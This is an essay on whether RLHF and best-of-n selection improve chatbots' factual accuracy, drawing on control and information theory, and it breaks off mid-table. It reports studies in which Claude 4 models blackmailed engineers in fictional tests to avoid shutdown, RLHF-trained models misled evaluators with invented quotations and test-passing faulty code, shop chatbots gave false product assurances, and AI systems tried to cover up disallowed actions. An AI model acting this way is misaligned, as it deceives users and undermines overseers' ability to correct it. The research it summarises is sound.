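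Training may also fail to pass some of the reward model's information to the policy. Dong and colleagues conjecture that a reward model usually generalises better than a policy because it only has to judge answers, not write them. They also warn that comparisons collected before training cover only a small part of the answers a model might give, and that training moves the policy far from where it began. In Anthropic's early RLHF work, the average ratio between an answer's probability under the trained policy and under the starting model passed e^25, or about 70 billion. Small changes per token can produce a ratio that large, since making each token of a 250-token answer 10% more probable is nearly enough. Dong and colleagues therefore favour collecting new comparisons in repeated rounds. If reward models do usually generalise better than policies, that is also a reason to keep the reward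 model running after training.

### Keeping the best of several answers

Best-of-n selection uses the reward model again at runtime. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) note that this method often performs as well as RLHF. They also propose a variant that draws n from a Poisson distribution for each prompt. They show that, under a standard simplifying assumption about the scores, this variant comes very close to the ideal policy t, with a divergence gap of at most 0.007 at the same expected reward. Selection at runtime can therefore substitute for training against the same reward model.

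Unlike the compiled version, best-of-n measures the actual drafts and acts on the measurements. This is a closed loop, but it controls the answer's score, not whether the answer is true. If the starting model from the mayor example writes eight answers, there is a 94% chance that at least one gives the right name, and the informed labeller's reward model will pick it. After the election, the unchanged reward model still gives the old mayor the top score, so the system gives a wrong name 94% of the time. With the other labeller's reward model, the chance of a wrong name reaches 94% with only four drafts, even before the election.

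Increasing n brings the output closer to what the reward model scores highly, so the output also reflects the reward model's bias.

A larger n also makes rare flaws in the reward model matter more. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Suppose a reward model is reliable except in its top 5% of scores, which go to poor answers. A single draft falls in that range one time in 20. The highest-scoring of 14 drafts falls there about half the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 does so 92% of the time.

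Khalaf and colleagues built almost exactly this case. They took 60,000 answers by a small language model to one prompt and corrupted the top of the score range so that higher scores there meant worse answers. As the number of drafts, n, grew, the true reward rose and then fell, while the corrupted score kept rising. With only the top 5% corrupted, a softer selection rule, which picks a draft at random but favours higher-scoring ones, did about 10% better than plain best-of-n from around 50 drafts onwards.

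A second experiment was closer to normal practice. The researchers treated an established reward model's scores as the "true" reward and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward peaked and then declined as n grew. In others the small reward model's scores conflicted with the true reward throughout, and not selecting at all worked best. The true reward was itself a model of human approval, so neither experiment measured factual accuracy.

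The paper's abstract calls the rise and fall inevitable, but under its theorem's assumptions, the true reward can keep improving as n grows, keep getting worse, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The outcome depends on how the reward model's errors relate to its scores.

The proposed remedies limit how hard the system optimises. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm that finds the best n, or the best setting of the softer rule, by calibrating once against true scores for a sample of answers. If the facts or the users' questions change later, someone has to calibrate again. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism, which means distrusting high scores that rest on little evidence, and leaves the reward model unchanged. It cites earlier work in which averaging several reward models reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. None of these methods gives the reward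 model new information about the world, so all of them would still rank the old mayor's name first.

### How far trained preferences carry

A compiled comparator would be more useful if it also worked in situations that training never covered, and there is some reason to hope it does. Lambert writes that RLHF generalises far better across domains than instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. He attributes this partly to the model learning from comparisons of whole responses and from examples of what to avoid.

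Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a case in which trained preferences did not carry over. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models, working as agents with tools, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the training meant to make these models helpful, honest and harmless used ordinary chat data for RLHF, with no agentic tool use. The researchers concluded that the models misbehaved mainly because this training did not cover such situations, rather than because some part of training had rewarded the behaviour. The models seem to have fallen back on patterns from their original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. Misbehaviour was also more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

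The formula for the ideal policy has a similar property. If the reward model gives every answer to a prompt the same score, the exponential factor cancels against Z and t(a) equals s(a), so each answer keeps the probability it had under the starting model.

The reward model had a gap in this case too. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios very similar to the test, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a language model judge found no misconduct. Training on these reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. The results were worse when they instead filtered transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF, which they think was poorly calibrated about good conduct in such settings. Running that preference model at runtime, as in best-of-n, would probably not have helped much either.

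Other training generalised much better. When the example responses explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which the model only advised users on their own dilemmas. That model also did better on a broader audit, whereas training on close copies of the test did not improve held-out audit scores. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they are stronger evidence about how trained behaviour generalises than about RLHF.

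Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the company's written account of how the model should behave, improved the model's conduct, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. It is less clear whether such gains last through long training on unrelated tasks, which Anthropic did not test in its 2026 work on using AI agents to correct alignment failures.

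Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have shown unwanted behaviour, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents show that alignment training still leaves gaps, though they do not prove that poor transfer was the cause. Kutasov and colleagues also found large differences between datasets that all showed good behaviour. Transfer is possible, but developers cannot assume it just because the training examples look right. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to see why a model acted as it did.

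Measuring transfer is also difficult, because nobody can test a model in every situation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports the surprising result that models that often reasoned that they might be under test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Even so, models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

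Good conduct can carry over to new situations in a way that facts cannot. A model that has learned not to blackmail anyone can apply that principle at a company absent from its training data, but learning the mayors of 500 towns gives it no principle for working out the mayor of another. Habits about facts, such as admitting ignorance or following a document in the prompt over memory, are closer to conduct and might carry over.

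The form of the training also matters for facts. Kutasov and colleagues taught models the contents of the constitution through either ordinary documents or chat exchanges. The models trained on documents recalled the contents better and made up less. The researchers suggest that chat training on unfamiliar facts might teach a model that the assistant character tends to invent answers on the subject. If so, rewarding a chatbot for correct answers it had no way of knowing could make it more willing to guess.

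## What human approval measures and when it tracks truth

The labeller is the sensor in RLHF's training loop, so facts can influence preference training only through her choices. Her choices track truth only if she can tell which answer is true and gives that enough weight.

A rater can check two summaries of a one-page letter by reading the letter. If the same rater has to compare two accounts of a medieval land dispute in five minutes and without sources, they can judge only how well each account reads.

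### When a labeller can check

Suppose one answer is true and the other is false but better written. Labellers who check the facts always choose the true answer, and labellers who don't check choose the false one 70% of the time. If a share c of labellers check, the true answer wins a comparison with probability c + 0.3(1 − c). The Bradley-Terry formula converts that probability into a difference in reward, which the formula for the ideal policy converts into a change in the odds of the true answer over the false one.

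| Share of labellers who check | True answer wins | Reward lead of the true answer | Effect of training on its odds, at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | Divided by 5.4 |
| 29% | 50% | 0 | None |
| 50% | 65% | 0.62 | Multiplied by 3.4 |
| 90% | 93% | 2.59 | Multiplied by 177 |

If fewer than 29% of labellers check the answer, training makes the false answer more common. Stronger optimisation makes this worse, just as raising a controller's gain worsens the error caused by a biased thermometer.

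Labellers who choose at random do less damage than labellers who share a bias. If those who don't check the answers pick at random instead of favouring the better-written one, the true answer wins more than half the time as long as some labellers check. Agreement between labellers is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time, but labellers who were all misled by the same confident style would also agree.

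The share of labellers who can check an answer varies between questions, and a reward model can learn what labellers favour for each kind of question. Preference training should therefore reduce factual errors mostly where labellers had evidence and could use it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* makes the related prediction that preference feedback will improve how well a model converses before it makes the model's statements more answerable to the facts.

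### Early results in favour of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures cover tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, human evaluators found small but significant improvements for most model sizes.

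GPT-3 had received no fine-tuning, however, so this comparison combines the effects of imitating good answers and of preference training. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), makes the same comparison. But the accompanying results also include the supervised model, which had learned only from example answers. The supervised model scored 0.206 on TruthfulQA and InstructGPT scored 0.413, so preference training roughly doubled the score. It also more than doubled the rate of made-up information, from 7.8% to 17.2%. The supervised stage had lowered that rate from GPT-3's level, and preference training reversed part of the reduction.

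This fits the prediction poorly, because the labellers could have checked a summary against the text. They ranked four to nine whole answers at a time, so an invented detail may have mattered less to them than fluency or completeness. Many of them may also have recognised the misconceptions in TruthfulQA without looking anything up. Both explanations are guesses. The gain on TruthfulQA may also be smaller than it looks. Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring overstated their models' improvement.

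Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, provide clearer evidence for RLHF. They gave a small language model questions and passages containing the information it needed. They trained it on 1,000 supervised examples, then collected feedback on its answers to about 2,800 more questions. For ordinary RLHF, workers compared pairs of answers, looking for any errors. For a second method, the same group of workers marked each sentence that the passages contradicted or did not support, along with irrelevant text and missing information. The researchers then trained a separate reward model to predict each kind of error.

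The reward model for facts flagged 25% of the supervised model's sentences as false or unverifiable. The share fell to 22% after ordinary RLHF and to 18% after the second method. The second method trained the model against this same reward model, which gives it an advantage on this measure. But people who checked answers to 200 test questions also found fewer factual errors after both kinds of training, and the fewest after the second method.

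The reward model for ordinary RLHF was a very noisy sensor here, predicting the workers' choices only 57% of the time. Training against it still reduced factual errors, but it also made the answers less relevant and more repetitive. The trained model had the passages in its prompt during testing as well as training, so its use of evidence improved rather than its memory for facts.

### More convincing without being more correct

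Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether approval can rise while accuracy stays the same. One task was to answer a two-choice question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. Both had known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the responses people approved were right.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward based on general chatbot preferences and another with a reward based on people's ratings of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check programs. People in a pilot study had tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation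 of 0.59 with human judgments, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgments.

The evaluators, 35 for reading and 10 for programming, did not know which model had produced an answer. Training raised their approval but hardly changed how often the answers were correct. The table shows how often the evaluators accepted wrong answers.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
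|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Lack of effort does not explain the change. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments, used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions for both models, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Labellers need enough time to use the evidence as well as access to it. These evaluators had the passage on screen, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read.

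Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. The programming model's code became harder to read, so evaluators relied on the few tests they wrote themselves. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The model's program for the same problem before RLHF passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

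Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards, and tested only two kinds of task. Their results show that an ordinary RLHF pipeline can have this effect, but are weak evidence of how large it is in current products. Some of the damage may also come from supervised training, before anyone compares two answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that standard fine-tuning often led models to state more false facts, partly because it trained them on knowledge that was new to them.

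### Ratings before and after the outcome

A labeller may also have to judge an answer before there is evidence of whether it is right. A customer who has just talked to a shop's chatbot can say whether the conversation was pleasant, but can't yet know whether the television will work as described.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot in a simulated shop. The chatbot saw a table of each product's features, while the customer saw at most the price and had to ask about the rest. A larger language model played the customer and rated the service at the end of each conversation. As the chatbot trained on these ratings, satisfaction rose, but customers increasingly bought products that did not meet their needs. Because no human gave feedback during this training, the result shows that rewarding immediate satisfaction can have this effect, but not how strong the effect would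 be with real customers' ratings.

*Machine Bullshit*, a later paper by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), measured what these chatbots claimed about the feature the customer wanted. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the chatbot based on Llama-3-8b said the product had it 12% of the time before RLHF and 68% afterwards. When the table left the feature unspecified, the rate of false assurances rose from 21% to 85%. The odds of a false assurance rose about 16-fold in the first case and 21-fold in the second.

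The researchers also asked the chatbots about the same facts in multiple-choice questions and used the probability of each answer to measure what the model internally represented as true. After RLHF, the chatbots' claims to customers followed these probabilities much less closely. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had stopped reporting the facts reliably, mostly without becoming confused about them.

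In this failure, unlike the one in the mayor example, the relevant fact was already in the prompt, so a search tool would only have supplied it again. A runtime check that compared the draft with the product table could have caught the error, and better feedback during training could have prevented it.

The *RLHS* experiments tried to improve feedback by simulating the outcome of the simulated customer's decision before collecting a rating. For example, the customer might discover that the television lacked the required resolution. The method can work even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot promised, so the chatbot cannot improve it by exaggerating. The training feedback therefore meets the independence condition for a good checker.

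Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. A developer who looked only at the ratings people gave right after the conversation would have seen almost no difference between ordinary RLHF (3.74 out of 5) and training with simulated outcomes (3.69). After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the ratings were 2.65 for ordinary RLHF and 3.71 for simulated outcomes. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64% with ordinary RLHF and 23% with simulated outcomes.

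Training with simulated outcomes also improved results on a set of hallucination tests unrelated to the shop. The starting model averaged 0.44, where higher is better, compared with 0.43 after ordinary RLHF and 0.50 after training with simulated outcomes. The habit of reporting the available evidence apparently carried over to other tasks, at least partly.

### Agreement with a user's false belief

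Labellers have another reason to choose a false answer when it agrees with a false belief in the prompt. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this bias makes a trained model more sycophantic. They divide possible answers to such a prompt into those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it. Under the ideal policy, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β), weighted by the starting model's probabilities, is higher for the agreeing answers than for the correcting ones. When the KL penalty is strong, this condition reduces to the agreeing answers having a higher average reward.

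For example, a user might wrongly write that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 and ask for details. The starting model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correction. With β at 0.5, training raises the rate of agreement to 40%. If the starting model had agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to 2.7%. Amplification is a problem mainly where the starting model is already unsure.

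How strongly labellers prefer an answer matters as well as which answer they prefer, so a few corrections that they find very convincing can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose labellers repeatedly choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. They choose agreement 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the comparisons, and correction 99% of the time in the remaining tenth. Labellers favour agreement in most comparisons, but the average log odds of choosing it are negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09), which slightly favours correction.

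Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with the reward models. Correction had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them.

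With best-of-n selection, generating more drafts led to more sycophantic answers on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and fewer on the other prompts. A runtime loop that measures approval can therefore produce the same errors as training on approval.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a false belief may prefer the answer that agrees with it. They have not tested this. If they are right, users' thumbs-up ratings, like those that contributed to the GPT-4o rollback, are riskier feedback than comparisons by independent labellers.

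The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy: a penalty on agreeing answers to prompts that contain a false belief. In the canal example the penalty is half a point, and the model goes back to agreeing 20% of the time. Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and someone who knows which beliefs are false. The original problem therefore remains for a labeller who could not check the date of the canal, because that labeller would not know the belief was false.

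### Replacing approval with a test or a record

Defenders of training-time methods can reply that all these failures come from a bad signal, not from the lack of a runtime check. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that asking which of two answers is better inevitably mixes quality with agreement, and that collecting more comparisons cannot separate them. "Inevitably" is too strong, since reward models favoured correction on most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts. But the paper is right about quantity, because if nobody checks the facts, more comparisons only give a more precise estimate of how often people prefer the false answer.

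With a verifiable reward, a computer, not a labeller, scores the output. It can run tests, use a proof checker, or compare a short factual answer with a record. For a longer answer, the system has to split the text into claims, find the relevant passage for each one, judge whether the passage supports the claim, and combine the judgments into a reward.

Wen and colleagues ran a version of their experiment that supports this reply. They trained models on the same two tasks but rewarded only correct answers. In programming, an answer had to pass all the tests, an average of 34 per problem, instead of just the two easiest. This time correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the original rewards. So most of the persuasion effect came from the training signal, and a better signal removed much of it without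 a runtime check.

The programming results also show that a reward from a computer can still be a poor measure. Both versions ran real tests, but faulty programs that looked right could pass two easy tests. Shapira and colleagues describe a verifiable reward that favours wrong outcomes as a failure of specification. Developers can often repair such a failure by adding tests, which is easier than changing what people find convincing.

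A narrow reward can leave other parts of an answer unimproved. In the reading task, the reward for correctness depended only on which option the model chose. The choices became more accurate, but the explanations were generally unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure. Users who need to understand or check an answer would benefit less from that training than the gain in accuracy suggests.

Rewards based on records can also change how much a model writes. In Wu and colleagues' system, each sentence earned a point if it passed the factual check and lost a point if it failed, before weighting. Adding a sentence that is probably true therefore tends to raise the total. A separate reward for relevance limited this effect. When the researchers cut the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2, the share of sentences flagged for factual errors fell from 24% to 14%. But the answers also became 46% longer,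 and the share of their text free of irrelevance or repetition fell from 64% to 43%. With no relevance reward, the model copied large parts of the passages.

Removing the factual reward and training only on relevance and completeness had the opposite effect. The model gave short, direct answers and stopped drawing on the passages. The share of flagged sentences rose to 36%, compared with about 27% for the supervised model on the same questions, so the answers were less accurate than with no reinforcement learning.

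If the reward were the percentage of claims that the records support, an answer with nine true claims and one false one would score 90%, while a single safe sentence would score 100%. A model trained this way could reduce its error rate by leaving out useful details, so evaluations of factual accuracy after such training also need to measure length and completeness. The score given to an answer that admits ignorance also affects whether a model learns to guess.

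### Limits of an accurate reward

An accurate reward can correct several of the faults described above. It can stop training from favouring persuasive errors and teach a model to report what its prompt contains. How much it improves recall depends on the information already stored in the starting model.

Suppose the reward is 1 for naming the right mayor and 0 for anything else, and β is 0.1. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of the right name by e^10, or about 22,000. If the starting model gives the right name 30% of the time, the ideal policy gives it almost every time. If the starting model gives it one time in a million, the ideal policy gives it only about 2% of the time.

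Real training would probably do worse, because it can reward only the answers that the model writes. With 100 attempts at the question, the chance that the right name appears even once is about one in 10,000. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT similarly describes RLHF as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. OpenAI used less than 2% as much computing power and data for RLHF as for the original training on text.

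Even an accurate reward goes out of date after an election, as the informed labeller's reward did. Retraining would not help unless someone had updated the records, because a system that checks answers against last year's list of mayors penalises the new mayor's name.

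## Facts missing from the weights and what a search adds

A controller that measures the system it acts on can often do better than one that does not, and information theory limits how much better. Applied to a chatbot, this limit suggests which questions the model will get wrong without a search engine and how much a search could help.

### Entropy and the limit on feedback

In information theory, observing an event of probability p gives −log₂ p bits of information. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (Lozano-Durán and Arranz, 2022) illustrates this with a coin. Seeing heads gives 1 bit if the coin is fair and none if it always lands heads.

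The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is the average information from observing it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair draw from eight possibilities has 3 bits, because 8 is 2³. Entropy is zero when only one value is possible.

H(X|C) stands for the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone learns C. The mutual information between the two is the uncertainty that C removes:

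I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C).

The mutual information is 1 bit if C is an accurate report of how a fair coin landed, and zero if C is a report about some other coin.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, use these quantities to compare open and closed loops. X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the action the controller picks. Bringing a system under control means moving it from many possible states to a few, which lowers its entropy. Their theorem is

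ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_closed is the entropy that the closed loop removes and ΔH_open is the most that any action chosen without a measurement can remove, whatever the starting odds. Each bit of measurement therefore removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Their own example is a logic gate that works like a lamp with a single toggle button. Suppose the lamp is in another room and is equally likely to be on or off. Pressing the button blind leaves the odds unchanged, so ΔH_open is zero. Someone who learns whether the lamp is on, which is one bit of information, can make sure it ends up off. A lamp with a separate "off" button needs no measurement, because pressing that button leaves the lamp off whether it started on or off.

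A short proof uses Touchette and Lloyd's remark, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, that a closed-loop controller is in effect a set of open-loop controllers, one for each sensor reading. After a given reading, the controller applies a fixed action to the states that are still possible, which reduces the uncertainty by at most ΔH_open. Averaged over readings, the uncertainty starts at H(X|C) = H(X) − I(X;C) and ends no lower than H(X) − I(X;C) − ΔH_open. An observer who never saw the reading is at least this uncertain, so the total reduction cannot exceed ΔH_open + I(X;C).

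### A mayor chosen by lot

Suppose that after a model's training ends, a council of eight draws lots to choose one of its members as mayor. The result has 3 bits of uncertainty, and the model's weights contain no information about it. A chatbot that always gives the same name has a one in eight chance of being right, and picking names at random does no better.

Now suppose a search reveals only the new mayor's party, and four parties have two councillors each. The search returns one of four equally likely results, which supplies 2 bits. The chatbot can give only one name for each result, so it is right in at most four of the eight outcomes, or half the time. A search that finds the mayor's name supplies all 3 bits, and the chatbot can be right every time.

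The limit of one in two holds because this search has only four possible results. A source that gives the right name 86% of the time, and otherwise one of the other seven at random, also supplies about 2 bits. A chatbot that repeats the source's answer is right 86% of the time, which is about the highest accuracy possible with 2 bits here.

The theorem applies here by analogy, because it concerns systems that a controller changes, and a chatbot does not change who is mayor. The chatbot can change the mismatch between its answer and the fact. If the councillors sit in a circle, the mismatch is the number of seats from the person the chatbot names to the real mayor. Naming someone else shifts every possible mismatch by the same number of seats, much as the toggle swaps on and off, so a blind change of answer removes no uncertainty about the mismatch. The analogy is still imperfect, because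 entropy measures how spread out the mismatches are, not how large they are. A chatbot that always named the councillor one seat to the left of the mayor would always be wrong, but its mismatch would have zero entropy.

### What the weights already contain

Touchette and Lloyd define open-loop control as control with zero mutual information between the system and the controller. By that definition, a model that learned that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 is not open-loop about the date, because training served as a measurement and the result is still stored in the weights.

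Weights can also contain some information about events after training. If the council votes instead of drawing lots, it might keep the sitting mayor 65% of the time and choose each of the other seven 5% of the time. The uncertainty falls from 3 bits to about 1.9, and a model that names the sitting mayor is right 65% of the time. The open-loop label fits best where the weights contain little information about the answer, as with recent events, local matters that few documents mention, and rare facts.

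Some very hard questions need no information beyond the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The statement of each problem determines its answer, so the model has to work out the answer but does not need outside information.

A search adds information only if its results depend on the fact in question. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* describes several ways a search can run normally and still add no information. The index may be out of date, or the system may cut a passage in half or return a page that resembles the question in wording but not in content. A long page about last year's council gives no information about a draw held this morning. A good page makes a right answer possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the model still has to use the page.

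The theorem also limits how often a chatbot can be right, but it does not set a minimum error rate, because a chatbot with no information about the draw could avoid every factual error by saying that it does not know.

### Three predictions

The open-loop view leads to three predictions about a model's factual errors:

1. Without a search, errors will concentrate on recent, local and rare facts.
2. More preference training will do little to correct them, because it does not tell the model who won the election.
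3. A search will help more with questions that an existing record can answer than with questions that need a fresh measurement.

Reynolds makes the first prediction more specific. He expects a model trained on text to retain the general form of a type of document better than its exact details, so it may write a convincing reference with the wrong authors, or invent a quotation or catalogue number. He also lists new measurements and precise quantities as likely sources of error, and expects few errors where many stable documents repeat the same fact. A search should be especially good at correcting invented references, because a record would supply the missing details.

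The first prediction hardly needs testing on a draw held after training, because a model without a search could get the result right only by luck. Rare facts from before the cutoff are a better test because the weights could have stored them. However, there are also statistical reasons to expect errors on facts that appear only once or twice in the training text.

### Rare facts with and without a search

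SimpleQA is a benchmark of short questions with one right answer each, many about obscure details. *SimpleQA Failure Analysis* gathers published scores from several sources.

| Model | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% |
| o1 | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 46.0% |
| o3 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1% |

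Even the best model in the table, a leading system of late 2025, gave no correct answer to more than a quarter of the questions. According to the same page, scores above 90% on outside leaderboards typically mean that the model could browse or use other tools. A gap of that size fits the first prediction, but the scores come from different models and testers. A search might also find a copy of the benchmark with its answers, which would make searching look more useful than it is for new questions.

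The table also offers some support for the second prediction. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 heavily with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and both scored lower than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI presented mainly as an advance in learning from larger amounts of text. This is what we would expect if recall of rare facts depends more on the original text training than on later training. The evidence is indirect because these models differ in many ways and none of the comparisons isolates preference training.

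Extended reasoning raised GPT-5's score by nine points. Thinking for longer cannot add a missing fact to the weights, so the gain probably comes from facts the model had stored but did not recall at once.

A model can score low on SimpleQA without making many false statements, because it can leave questions unanswered. On a revised version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right. So it answered about 19% of all the questions correctly and about 16% incorrectly, and left the rest unanswered.

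### Errors that remain when the evidence is available

Models still make factual errors when they can search. OpenAI measured four of its models on real ChatGPT traffic with browsing switched on.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
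| GPT-5, thinking version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

All four models could browse, so access to search does not explain why the thinking version of GPT-5 had about a third of o3's error rate. It may have searched more often, read the results more carefully, or made fewer unsupported claims. It did not lower its error rate just by saying less, since it made nearly as many correct claims per response as o3. OpenAI's chart does not show how much browsing helped, because it has no matching figures with browsing off.

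Summarisation tests come closer to separating missing facts from poor use of evidence, because the model has the source text in its prompt. TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* describes a leaderboard for which the company Vectara gives every model the same short news articles and counts the summaries that contain something the article does not. In August 2025 the share of such summaries ranged from about 0.8% for o3-mini to 4.9% for GPT-5 mini, with GPT-5 at 1.2–1.5%.

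GPT-5 failed to give the right answer to 45% of SimpleQA's obscure questions from memory, even with extended reasoning, but added unsupported material to fewer than one summary in 50. The two tasks differ in difficulty as well as in what the prompt contains, and an unsupported detail may happen to be true. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain unless missing information caused much of the failure on SimpleQA.

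The summaries that still contained invented material need another explanation, because the model already had the article it was summarizing. A search would not fix these errors, since at best it would return the same article.

### What the GPT-6.1 Terra figures compare

In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast and relatively cheap model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents it as a large improvement in factual accuracy, and some reports say that it cut errors from 53.6% to 16.7%. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), those figures compare it with an older model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on internal prompts chosen because they tend to induce errors. Both models were set to low reasoning effort, which limits how long they think before answering. The article also gives results at maximum effort, which are the basis for the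 following table.

| Model | Error rate at low effort | Error rate at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 16.7% | 4.3% |

OpenAI varied the model and the reasoning effort. Help Net Security does not mention search, and the figures do not compare a model with a search tool to the same model without one.

The table is still relevant to the open-loop view, because more effort alone removed over half of the older model's errors. If the models could not search, many of these errors were not due to missing facts, since the same weights avoided them with more time. The extra time may have led the model to recall more, detect a trap in the prompt or answer that it did not know. If the models could search, more effort may just have meant more searching, which would fit the open-loop view well.

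According to InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the result is specific to this benchmark and may differ in everyday conversations. Error rates on ordinary prompts are much lower. AIgazine, summarising OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2, reports errors in 0.8% of claims by that model's thinking version and at least one major error in 5.8% of its responses. The prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and a language model with web access graded the answers.

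In the same summary, 1.1% of claims by the thinking version of GPT-5 were wrong, compared with 4.5% in OpenAI's earlier chart. But 7.3% of its responses had a major error, compared with 4.8% in the earlier chart. A factual-error rate therefore depends on the model, the prompts and the grading method, so there is no single current rate to quote.

Comparisons within one test are more informative and mostly show improvement. GPT-5.1 was slightly worse than GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 was better than both. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. The reduction was 37.3% on difficult conversations that had led to complaints about factual errors.

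Developers have clearly removed many errors, which would not be expected if only a runtime check could help, as a crude version of the open-loop view holds. On the more careful version, outputs can improve wherever the weights or the prompt already contain the answer. These overall rates mix well-known facts with recent and obscure ones, so they don't show whether the improvement came from those cases. To test the view properly, OpenAI would have to report errors by type of fact, with search on and off.

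### An experiment on search and measurement

Testing the third prediction requires an experiment that varies both the tool and the type of question. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* proposes one in medicine but reports no results from real systems. Some questions could be answered from a record, such as which treatment a guideline recommends. Others would depend on a patient's current state, such as her blood pressure. Researchers would give the model a tool for searching the records, a measuring tool, or both.

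The invented numbers below show the pattern that Reynolds expects.

| Type of question | Correct with no tools | With search only | With measurement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is in a record | 50% | 85% | 52% |
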